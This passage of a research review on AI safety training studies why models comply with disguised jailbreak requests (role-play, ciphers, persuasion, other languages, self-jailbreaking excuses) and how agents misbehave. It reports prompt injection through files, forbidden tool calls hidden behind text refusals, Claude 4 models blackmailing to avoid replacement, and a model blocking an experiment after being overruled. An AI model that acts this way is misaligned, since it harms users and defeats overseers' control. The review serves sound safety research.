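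ThinkSafe lowered reasoning scores by at most 1 point, compared with 4 to 5 for SafeChain, and hardly raised over-refusal. SafeChain's prompts come from WildJailbreak, so HarmBench and StrongREJECT are the out-of-distribution tests. ThinkSafe's gains on them were at least as large as on WildJailbreak. This is encouraging, though many WildJailbreak prompts are disguised and therefore harder. The trained models still gave harmful responses to more than a quarter of HarmBench prompts.

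ThinkSafe's lead over SafeChain has two possible causes, because ThinkSafe changed both the model that writes the training responses and the instruction given to it. Zhang, Loye and colleagues had already shown that telling R1 to refuse firmly makes its traces far better training data. Lee and colleagues also report that training on their model's own filtered responses made it less safe when the instruction was left out. Most likely, the instruction accounts for much of the safety, while training on its own wording helps the model keep much of its reasoning ability.

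ThinkSafe also complicates the case for RL. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it produced safer responses than GRPO, the RL algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, while keeping similar reasoning ability and taking about one-seventh of the time. If that holds for larger models, some of RL's advantage over SFT may come from training on the model's own responses, which SFT can also do.

### What the comparisons hold constant

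| Comparison | The same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and other companies' models | Test prompts | Everything about the training |
| SFT and RL in *Beyond SFT* | Starting model, STAR-1 dataset | Training signal, writer of the responses, compute |
| SFT and ordinary RL in Peng and colleagues | Starting models, 5,000 prompts, number of runs | Training signal, writer of the responses, compute |
| Ordinary RL and RECAP | Also the RL algorithm | Inserted reasoning |
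| SafeChain and ThinkSafe | Starting models, source of the prompts | Writer of the traces, instruction to refuse |
| Beneficial-trait RL and its baseline | Starting model, compute, 95% of the data | The other 5% of the data |

The best-controlled comparison of safety methods here is between RECAP and ordinary RL, but it only tests a change within RL. The comparisons of SFT with RL are much less controlled. Even when both use the same prompts, SFT gets one fixed response to each prompt, while RL gets scores for many. RL also takes far more compute because the model keeps writing new responses as it trains. A fairer test would give SFT the same amount of compute and train it on responses written by the starting model and filtered by the RL reward model. The comparison of ThinkSafe with GRPO comes close to this, but on a very small model.

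The starting models are also a narrow group. Most of these experiments use small Qwen3 models or distilled versions of R1, and the distilled versions all learned from the same DeepSeek data. Granite gained only 0.02, which suggests that results on one model family may be a poor guide to another.

Fraser and colleagues' results imply a threshold of roughly 9 points for three runs per method. RECAP's lead over ordinary RL exceeds that threshold on both jailbreak sets and at both model sizes, and RL's lead over SFT on plain requests also exceeds it. The differences between SFT and ordinary RL on jailbreaks fall below it, ranging from 1 to 8 points, with SFT ahead in some comparisons and RL in others.

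## Disguised requests and other languages

A model that refuses a plain harmful request may comply when the same request comes as a scene from a story, in code or in another language. There are three main explanations:

- Missing knowledge: the model can't work out what the disguised request asks for, or doesn't know that it is harmful. Safety training would then have to teach it something new.
- Unused knowledge: the model can recognise the harm, but this doesn't control its answer. We would expect traces that identify the danger and then comply anyway, and a little training might fix the problem.
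- Surface cues: safety training taught the model to refuse prompts with a certain look. More training on plain requests would then do little for disguised ones.

A model that relies on surface cues may leave its knowledge unused for that very reason, so the last two can both be true.

### Taking the safest of many answers

If a model lacks the knowledge to refuse a disguised request, giving it more tries shouldn't help much. Wang, Qin and colleagues tested this in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025), using Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 plain harmful requests with direct refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. GPT-4o wrote all the responses, and none had a reasoning trace.

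The team tested the models on plain harmful requests and four kinds of disguise. They first took the most probable answer to each prompt, then sampled up to 128 answers and kept the safest. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for the 8-billion-parameter model. The last two columns are for the team's own training method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines.

| Test | Refusal training, one answer | Best of 8 | Best of 64 | Guided reasoning, one answer | Best of 8 |
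|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Role-play templates | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Pretend cipher | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| Persuasive appeals | 92.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 | 24.0 |

Wang, Qin and colleagues conclude that the refusal-trained model had enough knowledge about safety but didn't use it consistently. That may be right, but best-of-N is a very lenient test. If a model has probability p of answering a prompt safely, the chance that all N answers are unsafe is:

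(1 − p)^N

If a prompt counts as a failure only when all 64 answers are unsafe, a model that is safe 5% of the time would fail on just 4% of prompts. Safe@K instead counts a prompt as a failure if even one answer is unsafe.

Judge errors make the test even more lenient. The judge, Llama Guard 3, missed 4% of unsafe responses in the small test by Eiras and colleagues. If it missed 4% here, independently each time, a model that never answered safely would pass on 28% of prompts with 8 tries and 93% with 64. Errors on the same prompt are probably correlated, so the real effect should be smaller, but some of the improvement could come from the judge's errors.

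### What refusal training teaches

The effect of adding training data is better evidence for surface cues. The team had also trained the models on a smaller set of 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary requests. Moving to the larger set lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's attack success rate on plain requests from 7.5% to 3.5%, but raised it from 31.5% to 45.5% on role-play templates and from 50% to 58% on the pretend cipher. The 70-billion-parameter model also got worse on role-play, from 55% to 70%, though both models improved on past-tense requests. The larger set had 12 times as many ordinary requests, so some of the increase in attack success may have come from the models becoming more willing to follow instructions.

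The team explains these failures with a result from domain adaptation, the study of how a model trained on one distribution performs on another:

error on disguised requests ≤ error on plain requests + d + λ

Here d is the distance between the two kinds of request in the model's internal representations, and λ is an error that training can't remove. Refusal training makes the first term small, but when d is large, that guarantees little about disguised requests.

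To examine d, the team projected the models' activations onto two dimensions. In the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests clustered well apart from harmless ones, while the disguised requests lay away from that cluster and mixed with the harmless ones. After guided reasoning training, almost all the attacks separated from the harmless requests. This fits the surface-cue explanation, but the team did not measure d, and the projections would also fit a model that fails to recognise the disguised requests as harmful.

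### Training on guided reasoning

Safety Reasoning with Guidelines resembles the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, except that its guidelines describe how to reason, not which requests to refuse:

1. GPT-4o receives a harmful request with instructions to work in steps, consider several approaches, criticise its own reasoning and score its safety from 0 to 1. Before answering, it has to look back at the scores and revise the answer to fit them.
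2. One model checks that the trace follows the guidelines, and Llama Guard 3 checks that the answer is a refusal.
3. The team deletes the guidelines and fine-tunes the model on the request, trace and answer.

Compared with refusal training, this lowered attack success across the four disguises by an average of 45 points for the smaller model and 54 for the larger one. The advantage also appeared on Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, except that Gemma did worse on plain requests with the smaller dataset. There were only 50 persuasive prompts, but the differences are too large for the choice of prompts to explain.

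An experiment with parts of the guidelines shows where the improvement came from. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the smaller dataset and measured attack success:

| Training | Role-play templates | Pretend cipher |
|---|---|---|
| Direct refusals | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning in steps | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| With self-criticism and safety scores | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| With revision based on the scores | 4.5% | 0.5% |

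Step-by-step reasoning was nearly enough to defend against the pretend cipher but did almost nothing against role-play. In one example, the model with safety scores gave its reasoning 0.0, the worst possible score, and then wrote the harmful answer. It had detected the harm, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the failure. The requirement to revise the answer made the response depend on whether harm had been detected.

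The method was much weaker against the attack that keeps revising its prompts, which succeeded on 68% of requests to the smaller guided model and 58% to the larger one. Adding a one-sentence reminder to consider safety even in imaginary situations cut these rates to 14% and 4%. The same reminder helped the refusal-trained models much less. It left the smaller one at 96% and lowered the larger one from 94% to 84%. But the team wrote the reminder after seeing which attacks had worked, so this isn't a test on unfamiliar disguises.

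Methods that act directly on a model's internal activations can also close the gap. The team compared two of them with its own method, guided reasoning training, starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Persuasive appeals succeeded 26% of the time after guided reasoning training, but only 4% and 2% of the time after the other two. The team tested usefulness on mathematics, code and tool use, which don't measure over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from general caution.

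### Switching off the parts used for reasoning

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* whether refusals depend on reasoning at all. They worked with chat models, not reasoning models, and looked at attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between words.

They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the output of every head. One set of probes classified requests as harmful or harmless, and another classified answers to commonsense questions as correct or wrong. Accuracy on the first task was near 100% from the earliest layers. On the second, it stayed around 50%, or chance, through the first 11 layers and passed 60% only later.

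The team then took the 10% of heads in those 11 layers that did best on the commonsense questions and set their weights to zero.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.4% → 23.8% | 100.0% → 99.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.7% → 33.4% | 99.6% → 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3% → 32.8% | 97.0% → 98.2% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models refuse without understanding why a request is harmful. The result is consistent with that, but the experiment has several problems. The heads they switched off came from layers where the probes did little better than chance, so it is doubtful that those heads were specifically important for reasoning. Switching off the same number of random heads would have been a useful control. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so the probes could have been detecting style rather than harmfulness.

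The bigger limitation is that the harmful prompts were undisguised. A model can refuse "how do I build a bomb" without reasoning about it and still need to reason about a disguised version. The result also may not apply to reasoning models, since Peng and colleagues changed such models' safe rates by tens of points just by replacing the start of the reasoning trace.

### Models that reason their way into complying

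Reasoning can also undo a refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied models that had been further trained on harmless mathematics, science or code. Given a plain harmful request, such a model often writes in its reasoning trace that the request is dangerous, then makes up an excuse for answering, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. For example, one model was asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop. It assumed that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the prompt suggested this. Other excuses were that the question was hypothetical, or was for a story or a class.

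On StrongREJECT, models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters had attack success rates below 5% before the reasoning training and between 60% and 95% after it. GPT-5 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as a successful attack, even if the answer was mostly unhelpful with one useful detail. Between 20% and 60% of the successful attacks had a self-jailbreaking sentence in the trace, so many of them need another explanation.

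In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had correctly described the request as harmful or illegal in its trace. When the researchers asked the models directly whether each request was safe, the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. But all the requests were harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The traces are therefore better evidence that the models recognised the harm.

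Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses mattered in s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning problems. They found directions in the model's activations that corresponded to complying and to perceiving harm. In 102 cases, they stopped the trace at an excuse and had the model rewrite that sentence until it was no longer an excuse. The original sentence lowered the measure of perceived harm by 2.9 on average and raised the measure of compliance by 3.1. The replacement sentence barely changed either measure.

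Artificially raising the model's perception of harm after the excuse also made it refuse more often. The test would be stronger if it included harmless prompts too, because a model pushed to perceive harm might refuse anything.

A very small amount of safety data prevented most of the damage. The researchers retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples from STAR-1 added to its 1,000 problems, and did the same with a Llama model. The table shows attack success rates, in percent:

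| Test | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama 8B | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain | 80.2 | 4.9 | 81.7 | 8.1 |
| Requests in the past tense | 88.6 | 16.8 | 89.4 | 17.2 |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7 | 19.7 | 94.1 | 24.6 |
| Attack adapted to the model | 85.4 | 14.3 | 87.2 | 16.7 |
| Attacker writes the start of the response | 92.1 | 14.6 | 93.8 | 14.4 |

The safety examples contained only plain harmful requests, yet most of the gain carried over to disguised ones. For s1.1-7B, the failure rate fell by 75 points on plain requests and 71 on WildJailbreak, a transfer gap of about 4 points. After training, the failure rate was still four times as high on WildJailbreak as on plain requests. More examples of the same kind helped only a little. Using all of STAR-1 lowered the Llama model's failure rate on WildJailbreak from 24.6% to 21.4%. Yong and Bach suggest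 that the training data needs disguised requests too.

Fifty examples probably can't teach a model to recognize disguised harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already refused nearly all plain harmful requests, so the examples may have preserved refusals that the reasoning training would otherwise have weakened. About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in the trace, but the model refused anyway. The researchers checked that the model kept its reasoning ability, but did not test whether it refused harmless requests.

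Reasoning doesn't always make models less safe. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, found that the distilled R1 models were consistently less safe than the models they came from, but the three safest of 32 open models were reasoning models.

### Refusals in other languages

A developer might try to make a model refuse harmful requests in many languages by training it on a safer model's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, using OpenAI's o1-mini as the safer model. They fine-tuned three smaller models on o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the models on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. The test languages included Swahili and Javanese, which were not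 in the training set.

Of the three models, only Qwen3-8B is a reasoning model, and it was trained here without reasoning traces. The table shows jailbreak success rates in percent. The third column is averaged over four or five training runs.

| Model | Before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (chat) | 12.5 | 12.4 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B (chat) | 5.0 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
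| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 5.7 | 8.6 | 4.0 |

The abstract reports that the training made every model less safe, by up to 16.6 points. The 16.6-point rise comes from a single Gemma run, and Gemma's average rise was 14.7 points. Llama's rate didn't change significantly, though the model gave more irrelevant or meaningless responses. Qwen3's rise was small but consistent across runs.

The type of refusal seems to have mattered more than the language. Gemma's rate rose by 14 points even in the group containing Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, for which it presumably had plenty of pretraining text. A judge model classified 33% of o1-mini's responses as "boundary" refusals, which are safe but discuss the harmful subject at length. When the researchers trained only on the 57% it classified as simple refusals, Llama and Qwen3 became safer than they were originally, and Gemma's loss of safety roughly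 halved. Zhang, Loye and colleagues found something similar with traces that refuse the harmful part of a request but consider going along with the rest.

The filter also removed a third group of responses, about 10% of the total, which could include answers that complied with the request. So the improvement may not come entirely from dropping the boundary refusals. Even with the filter, Qwen3 lost some reasoning ability, and its score on school mathematics fell from 92.1% to 87.7%.

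The results for the unseen languages depended on the model. Before training, 87% of Qwen3's responses in Swahili were irrelevant or meaningless. Training lowered that share by about 10 points and raised the share of unsafe responses by a similar amount. Qwen3 had been safe partly because it couldn't answer, and it became less safe as it became more fluent. The success rate of jailbreaks against Llama, by contrast, fell by about 3 points in both Swahili and Javanese.

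This experiment can't measure how well English safety training carries over, because the training data covered ten languages and there was no English-only version. Hu and colleagues provide a better comparison. They fine-tuned four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, all in English. One version learned only the answers. The other also learned explanations by GPT-4o of why each request was harmful or harmless and how to reach the answer. The table gives average attack success rates over the four models, in percent:

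| Test prompts | Starting models | Answers only | Explanations and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.4 | 33.5 | 11.8 |
| Changed writing style | 63.8 | 25.5 | 9.6 |
| Persuasion | 15.6 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Encoding | 1.6 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Other languages | 62.2 | 33.6 | 7.1 |

For all four models, training on explanations lowered attack success in languages such as French and Tamil far more than training on answers alone did. This is good evidence that English safety training can carry over to other languages, and that reasoning helps. We can learn very little from the encoded prompts. Even the starting models, which had no safety training, rarely gave harmful answers to them, probably because they couldn't decode the requests.

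### Training on trick questions

If models fail because they follow the surface of a prompt, training them to look past it might help even when the training prompts have nothing to do with safety. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried this with 72,000 "cunning" questions based on posts from Ruozhiba, a Chinese internet forum. One question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there.

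The training doesn't give the model fixed answers to imitate. The model writes its own response, and a frozen copy of it, which also sees a note explaining the trick, goes over the same text. Training then brings the model's word probabilities closer to the copy's:

loss = sum over words of ½ × [KL(copy ‖ model) + KL(model ‖ copy)]

The team tested three reasoning models, the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in four versions each: with no further training, trained on the trick questions, trained on about 5,000 safety examples, and trained on the trick questions and then the safety examples. Half of the safety examples were harmful requests, none of them jailbreak prompts, and half were harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The table averages the results for the three models. The first three columns give the percentage of responses that a judge labelled unsafe or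 controversial, and the last gives over-refusal on XSTest.

| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 80.7 | 61.3 | 4.3 |
| Trick questions | 40.0 | 61.0 | 57.3 | 2.8 |
| Safety examples | 30.4 | 74.0 | 55.7 | 6.9 |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 19.7 | 55.7 | 48.7 | 8.5 |

Strata-Sword mixes direct and disguised requests, and SafeDialBench contains conversations of several turns. On WildJailbreak, training on the trick questions helped more than training on the safety examples. Training on the trick questions alone also reduced over-refusal, so that gain is unlikely to come from general caution. Training on both led to slightly more over-refusal than training on the safety examples alone.

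The comparison between the last two rows is well controlled, because both versions received the same safety examples in the same order with the same settings and differed only in whether they had first trained on the trick questions. Training on the trick questions first gave better results in all nine pairings of model and test, by 12 points on average. It also helped before SInternal, a stronger safety method, but the average gain was only 2.4 points, and two of the nine results got worse.

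Two missing controls leave the cause of the gain uncertain. The team didn't train a version on ordinary questions with the same method, so the gain could come from the method instead of the tricks. They also didn't remove the 681 questions, just under 1% of the set, that they had classified as safety-related. Even that few could matter, since Yong and Bach changed a model's behaviour drastically with 50 safety examples. The 681 are trick questions, not standard refusals, but the notes given to the frozen copy may contain safety guidance. Each result also comes from a single training run.

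The team's analysis of the traces is more informative about the three explanations. A judge model compared traces from the last two versions on about 470 disguised prompts per model, without knowing which version wrote which. The share of traces that correctly identified the real request changed by only −1.9, 0.9 and 1.1 points in the three models. But the share in which a safety rule began to govern the reasoning before any harmful planning rose by 14.2, 15.7 and 15.3 points, and all three intervals exclude zero. Wang, Xu and colleagues had expected the trick questions to teach models to recognize disguised requests, but after safety training the models seem instead to have applied safety rules more often to requests they could already recognize.

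### Weighing the explanations

Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for most failures on English prompts. It better explains failures on rare languages and difficult encodings, but in those cases missing knowledge often makes a model safer, because a model can't fulfil a request it can't understand. This protection may disappear as models become more capable. In the experiment by Wang, Qin and colleagues, the pretend cipher worked on 94.5% of requests to the refusal-trained 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 58% for the smaller one.

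The evidence that models rely on surface cues to decide what to refuse comes mainly from models trained to refuse without a reasoning trace. Extra training on plain refusals made these models more vulnerable to role-play, and their internal representations grouped disguised harmful requests with harmless ones. The experiment on attention heads adds only a little evidence because it didn't test disguised requests.

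For reasoning models, the explanation with the most support is that they recognize harm but don't act on that knowledge. In the self-jailbreaking traces, models identify the harm and then excuse it, and the trick questions changed what models did about a disguised request more than whether they identified it. But self-jailbreaking happens on plain requests, so it can't by itself explain why disguising a request makes models less safe. Both results also depend on reading traces, which may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

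A more direct test would be to collect the disguised requests that a reasoning model answers, then ask the same model, in a separate conversation, what each request means and whether it is harmful. Correct answers would suggest that the model had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when it answered the request, while wrong answers would suggest that it lacked the knowledge or relied on surface cues. Yong and Bach did something similar, but only with plain requests.

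## From conversation to tool-using agents

The disguised requests in the previous section still came from a user, and the model only had to write a reply. An agent is a language model that a software scaffold connects to tools such as email, files and a command line. It works through many steps, its actions have direct effects, and it can do harm that nobody asked for.

### What changes when a model has tools

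Suppose a user asks an agent to deal with an overdue bill. While searching the family's email for the invoice, the agent finds a message containing the bank password of the user's aunt. It could use the password to pay the bill from her account. The agent discovers this option by itself, among pages of irrelevant text, and rejecting it makes the task harder. Learning to refuse requests for phishing messages gives a model no practice at rejecting harmful options it finds during a task.

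Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young extend their argument about questionnaires to training. Most alignment training compares short replies to short prompts, so good behaviour also has to carry over from answering a question to acting in a situation. Training inside one scaffold only partly solves this problem, because other companies can put the model in scaffolds its developer never tried. The paper cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and say the usual size of the gap is unknown.

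The scaffold might matter too. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid hostile instructions in the files, emails and web pages that an agent reads while working. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did what the attacker wanted in 40.0% of cases in one scaffold and 48.6% in another. They conclude that safety depends on the model and scaffold together. That is plausible, but the benchmark has only 120 cases, so an unpaired difference of 8.6 points has a standard error of more than 6 points and could easily be chance.

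### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether models that decline in text also hold back with their tools. They gave six models mock tools for work in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven scenarios in which the user asked for data that the agent should not access. Two of the seven requests were plain, and five used jailbreak methods. The researchers ran every scenario under all combinations of:

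- three system prompts: neutral, with a safety reminder, or with encouragement to use tools
- two wordings, one naming the tool and one describing only the goal
- three kinds of oversight: none, silent logging, or blocking of forbidden calls
- three repeated runs

Including 12 control scenarios that asked for permitted data, this produced 17,420 usable interactions, of which 13,533 involved forbidden requests.

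A program compared each tool call with fixed rules, so the main score doesn't depend on a judge model. Let F(x) be the set of forbidden calls that the model attempts in interaction x. The tool use is safe if F(x) is empty. The paper's new measure combines the tool calls with the final message:

GAP(x) = 1 if the final text refuses and reveals no private data, and F(x) is not empty; otherwise 0

The table shows the percentage of interactions with safe tool use, with 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals in brackets. The last column gives the GAP rate under the neutral prompt.

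| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools | GAP, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 (77–83) | 95 (93–97) | 74 (71–77) | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 (27–34) | 73 (69–76) | 16 (13–19) | 21 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 (30–37) | 57 (54–61) | 24 (21–27) | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 (18–24) | 38 (34–41) | 50 (46–53) | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 (27–34) | 64 (60–67) | 25 (22–28) | 8 |
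| GLM-4.7 | 23 (20–26) | 60 (56–64) | 15 (13–18) | 7 |

Every model sometimes refused in text after making a forbidden call. Even with the safety reminder, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of interactions. The worst case was GPT-5.2 when encouraged to use tools. It refused in text 266 times, all of which would have counted as safe if a company monitored only the text, but in 211 of them (79.3%, interval 74% to 84%) it had also made a forbidden call.

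Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that text safety does not transfer to tool calls. They didn't send the same requests to the models without tools, so the results don't measure how much safer the models are in chat. Under the neutral prompt, all six models also made a forbidden call and then revealed private data far more often than they made a forbidden call while refusing in text (the GAP rate). GPT-5.2 leaked data this way in 46% of interactions, compared with a GAP rate of 21%.

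The scoring used the final message, which comes after the tool calls. A model therefore counts as a GAP case if it fetched a patient's record, saw what it was and then declined to pass it on. The call may still be a violation, as the paper argues, but the model did not refuse first and then act anyway.

The intervals are too narrow for claims about agents in general. Each is calculated as if its roughly 756 interactions were independent, but they come from only 42 scenarios, with 18 interactions each. If interactions in the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, GPT-5.2's interval under the neutral prompt would run from about 21% to 41%. The researchers did repeat their comparisons between system prompts with one run per configuration, and 13 of the 16 significant differences remained significant.

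Claude's lead is also hard to interpret. Under the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of interactions. In interactions with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. The researchers attribute most of Claude's lead to avoiding tools rather than to better judgement. But in four of the six fields, any call to a data tool was forbidden, so making no call was the right response to requests in those fields. To separate caution from tool avoidance, we would need to know how often each model completed the permitted tasks.

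Cartagena and Teixeira's suggested explanation is that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the words. Their results count against a complete separation, because a few sentences of safety instructions raised the rate of safe tool use by 15 to 42 points. Some of the failures resemble those in the self-jailbreaking experiments. In 222 of 254 unsafe interactions that a keyword search classified, Claude's reasoning mentioned the risk before the model went ahead. In a separate run with blocking switched on, Claude recognised a jailbreak but still tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if necessary. The benchmark's rules blocked those calls, which would otherwise have succeeded.

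### Gaps in coverage and reversion to pretraining

Anthropic met the same problem in its own training. In 2025, it had tested models as company email agents that learned they were about to be replaced and could prevent it by blackmailing an engineer. Claude 4 models sometimes did. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three explanations:

- Safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
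- The behaviour had spread from training for other abilities.
- Safety training had not covered situations like this, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers favour the last of these explanations. Anthropic's harmlessness training data for Claude 4 was nearly all chats without tools. They think the model treats the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way science fiction about AI often does.

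Two experiments support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as we would expect if safety training had attached good behaviour to one character. The team also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AIs, followed by ordinary chat data. Misalignment fell significantly, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger mixture of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

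The evidence against the other explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues note that misalignment kept falling during reinforcement learning (RL), even in a model without the special documents. But that run used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it can't show whether training on code or other skills contributed to the original problem. Stories about good AIs could also reduce misalignment whatever its cause.

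### Advice to users as training for agents

The obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. They first tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 10,000 responses in which the AI avoided those means, but this helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses after adding instructions to the system prompt to be open and to respect rules and human decisions, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation instead of ignoring the temptation.

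The table shows average misalignment for Claude Sonnet 4 on three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, plain safe responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
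| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting step | – | 19% |

In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it with them, with no tools and nothing at stake for the AI. Even so, training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. (The post's opening summary gives the result as zero.) The advice-trained model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misconduct. Training on the test-like scenarios had mostly improved scores on the test itself.

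This is a striking case of transfer from conversation to agents, but the last row of the table shows that the advice data hardly helped without its final production step, in which Claude reread each response beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. The responses to the test-like scenarios apparently weren't rewritten this way, so the two datasets differ in the quality of their responses as well as in their prompts. Rewriting those responses in the same way would show how much the advice format contributes.

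Another limit for reasoning models is that Kutasov and colleagues made all of these datasets with extended thinking turned off. The "reasoning" that helped was an explanation in the visible response, so the results don't show what effect the same content would have if a model learned to write it in its reasoning trace.

Changing the setting of the training prompts helped too. For RL, the team took chat environments with harmful requests and added tool definitions, which the model never needed, and longer, more varied system prompts. The users' messages stayed the same. Scores on the agentic tests improved faster than with the plain chats. The post calls the effect substantial in one place and small but significant in another. Since the tools and the system prompts changed together, we can't tell which of them mattered.

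Kutasov and colleagues list several limitations:

- The methods don't replace good RL, and would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.
- The tests cover a few scenarios, so a score of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 is not a guarantee about others.
- Most experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other companies' models may respond differently.
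- The team doesn't fully understand why the methods work.

The concern about untested scenarios was justified. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed newer models in a scenario where an AI company's agent had objected to an experiment and its managers had overruled it. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs (40%, Wilson interval 22% to 61%), though it told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would cause trouble, partly by testing them on this model, so the 40% rate isn't an estimate of its usual behaviour.

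In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported similar transfer. Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic single-turn advice conversations improved Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour in all four unfamiliar settings tested, two of them agentic. However, some versions became worse at using tools because the conversations contained no tool calls. The team notes that this can distort safety measurements, since an agent that can't use its tools may look like one that refuses to misuse them. Mixing in ordinary training data helped prevent the loss of tool-use ability.

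The beneficial-trait training by Jagadeesh and colleagues also made their model less deceptive in tasks with tools, although the added data did not train for good behaviour with tools. When the added data contained only health conversations, the score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, though the model still cheated often. The other 95% of the training mixture was the company's standard RL data, which may have included agentic tasks, so the result doesn't show that training on conversation alone is enough.

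### Teaching the reasons before the examples

Example conversations may transfer badly partly because several different motives would produce the same responses. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with cheese. If every training example shows a preference for cream cheese over Brie, the preference could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or only a taste in cheese.

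Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Li and colleagues used it to train two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents about a different model specification. One specification attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and the other to pro-American values. Both copies then received the same fine-tuning on cheese preferences. The first came to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The documents evidently influenced what each model learned from identical examples.

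Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the demonstration on six models and found the effect much less reliable. They wanted to separate it from a simpler one, in which pro-American documents make a model more pro-American whatever happens later. If T is how strongly a model shows a value, M is midtraining and F is fine-tuning on cheese, the quantity of interest is another difference of differences:

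T(with M, with F) − T(without M, with F) − T(with M, without F) + T(without M, without F)

The results, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −4.0 (−8.3 to 0.3) | 16.0 (11.0 to 21.0) |
| Gemma | 11.5 (6.9 to 16.2) | 4.3 (0.4 to 8.1) |
| OLMo | −0.8 (−5.6 to 3.9) | 9.2 (4.9 to 13.6) |
| Qwen | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.8) | 2.0 (−2.9 to 6.9) |
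| Mistral Nemo | 19.9 (13.9 to 26.0) | 1.0 (−3.2 to 5.2) |
| Granite | 8.4 (3.9 to 12.9) | 6.2 (1.9 to 10.6) |

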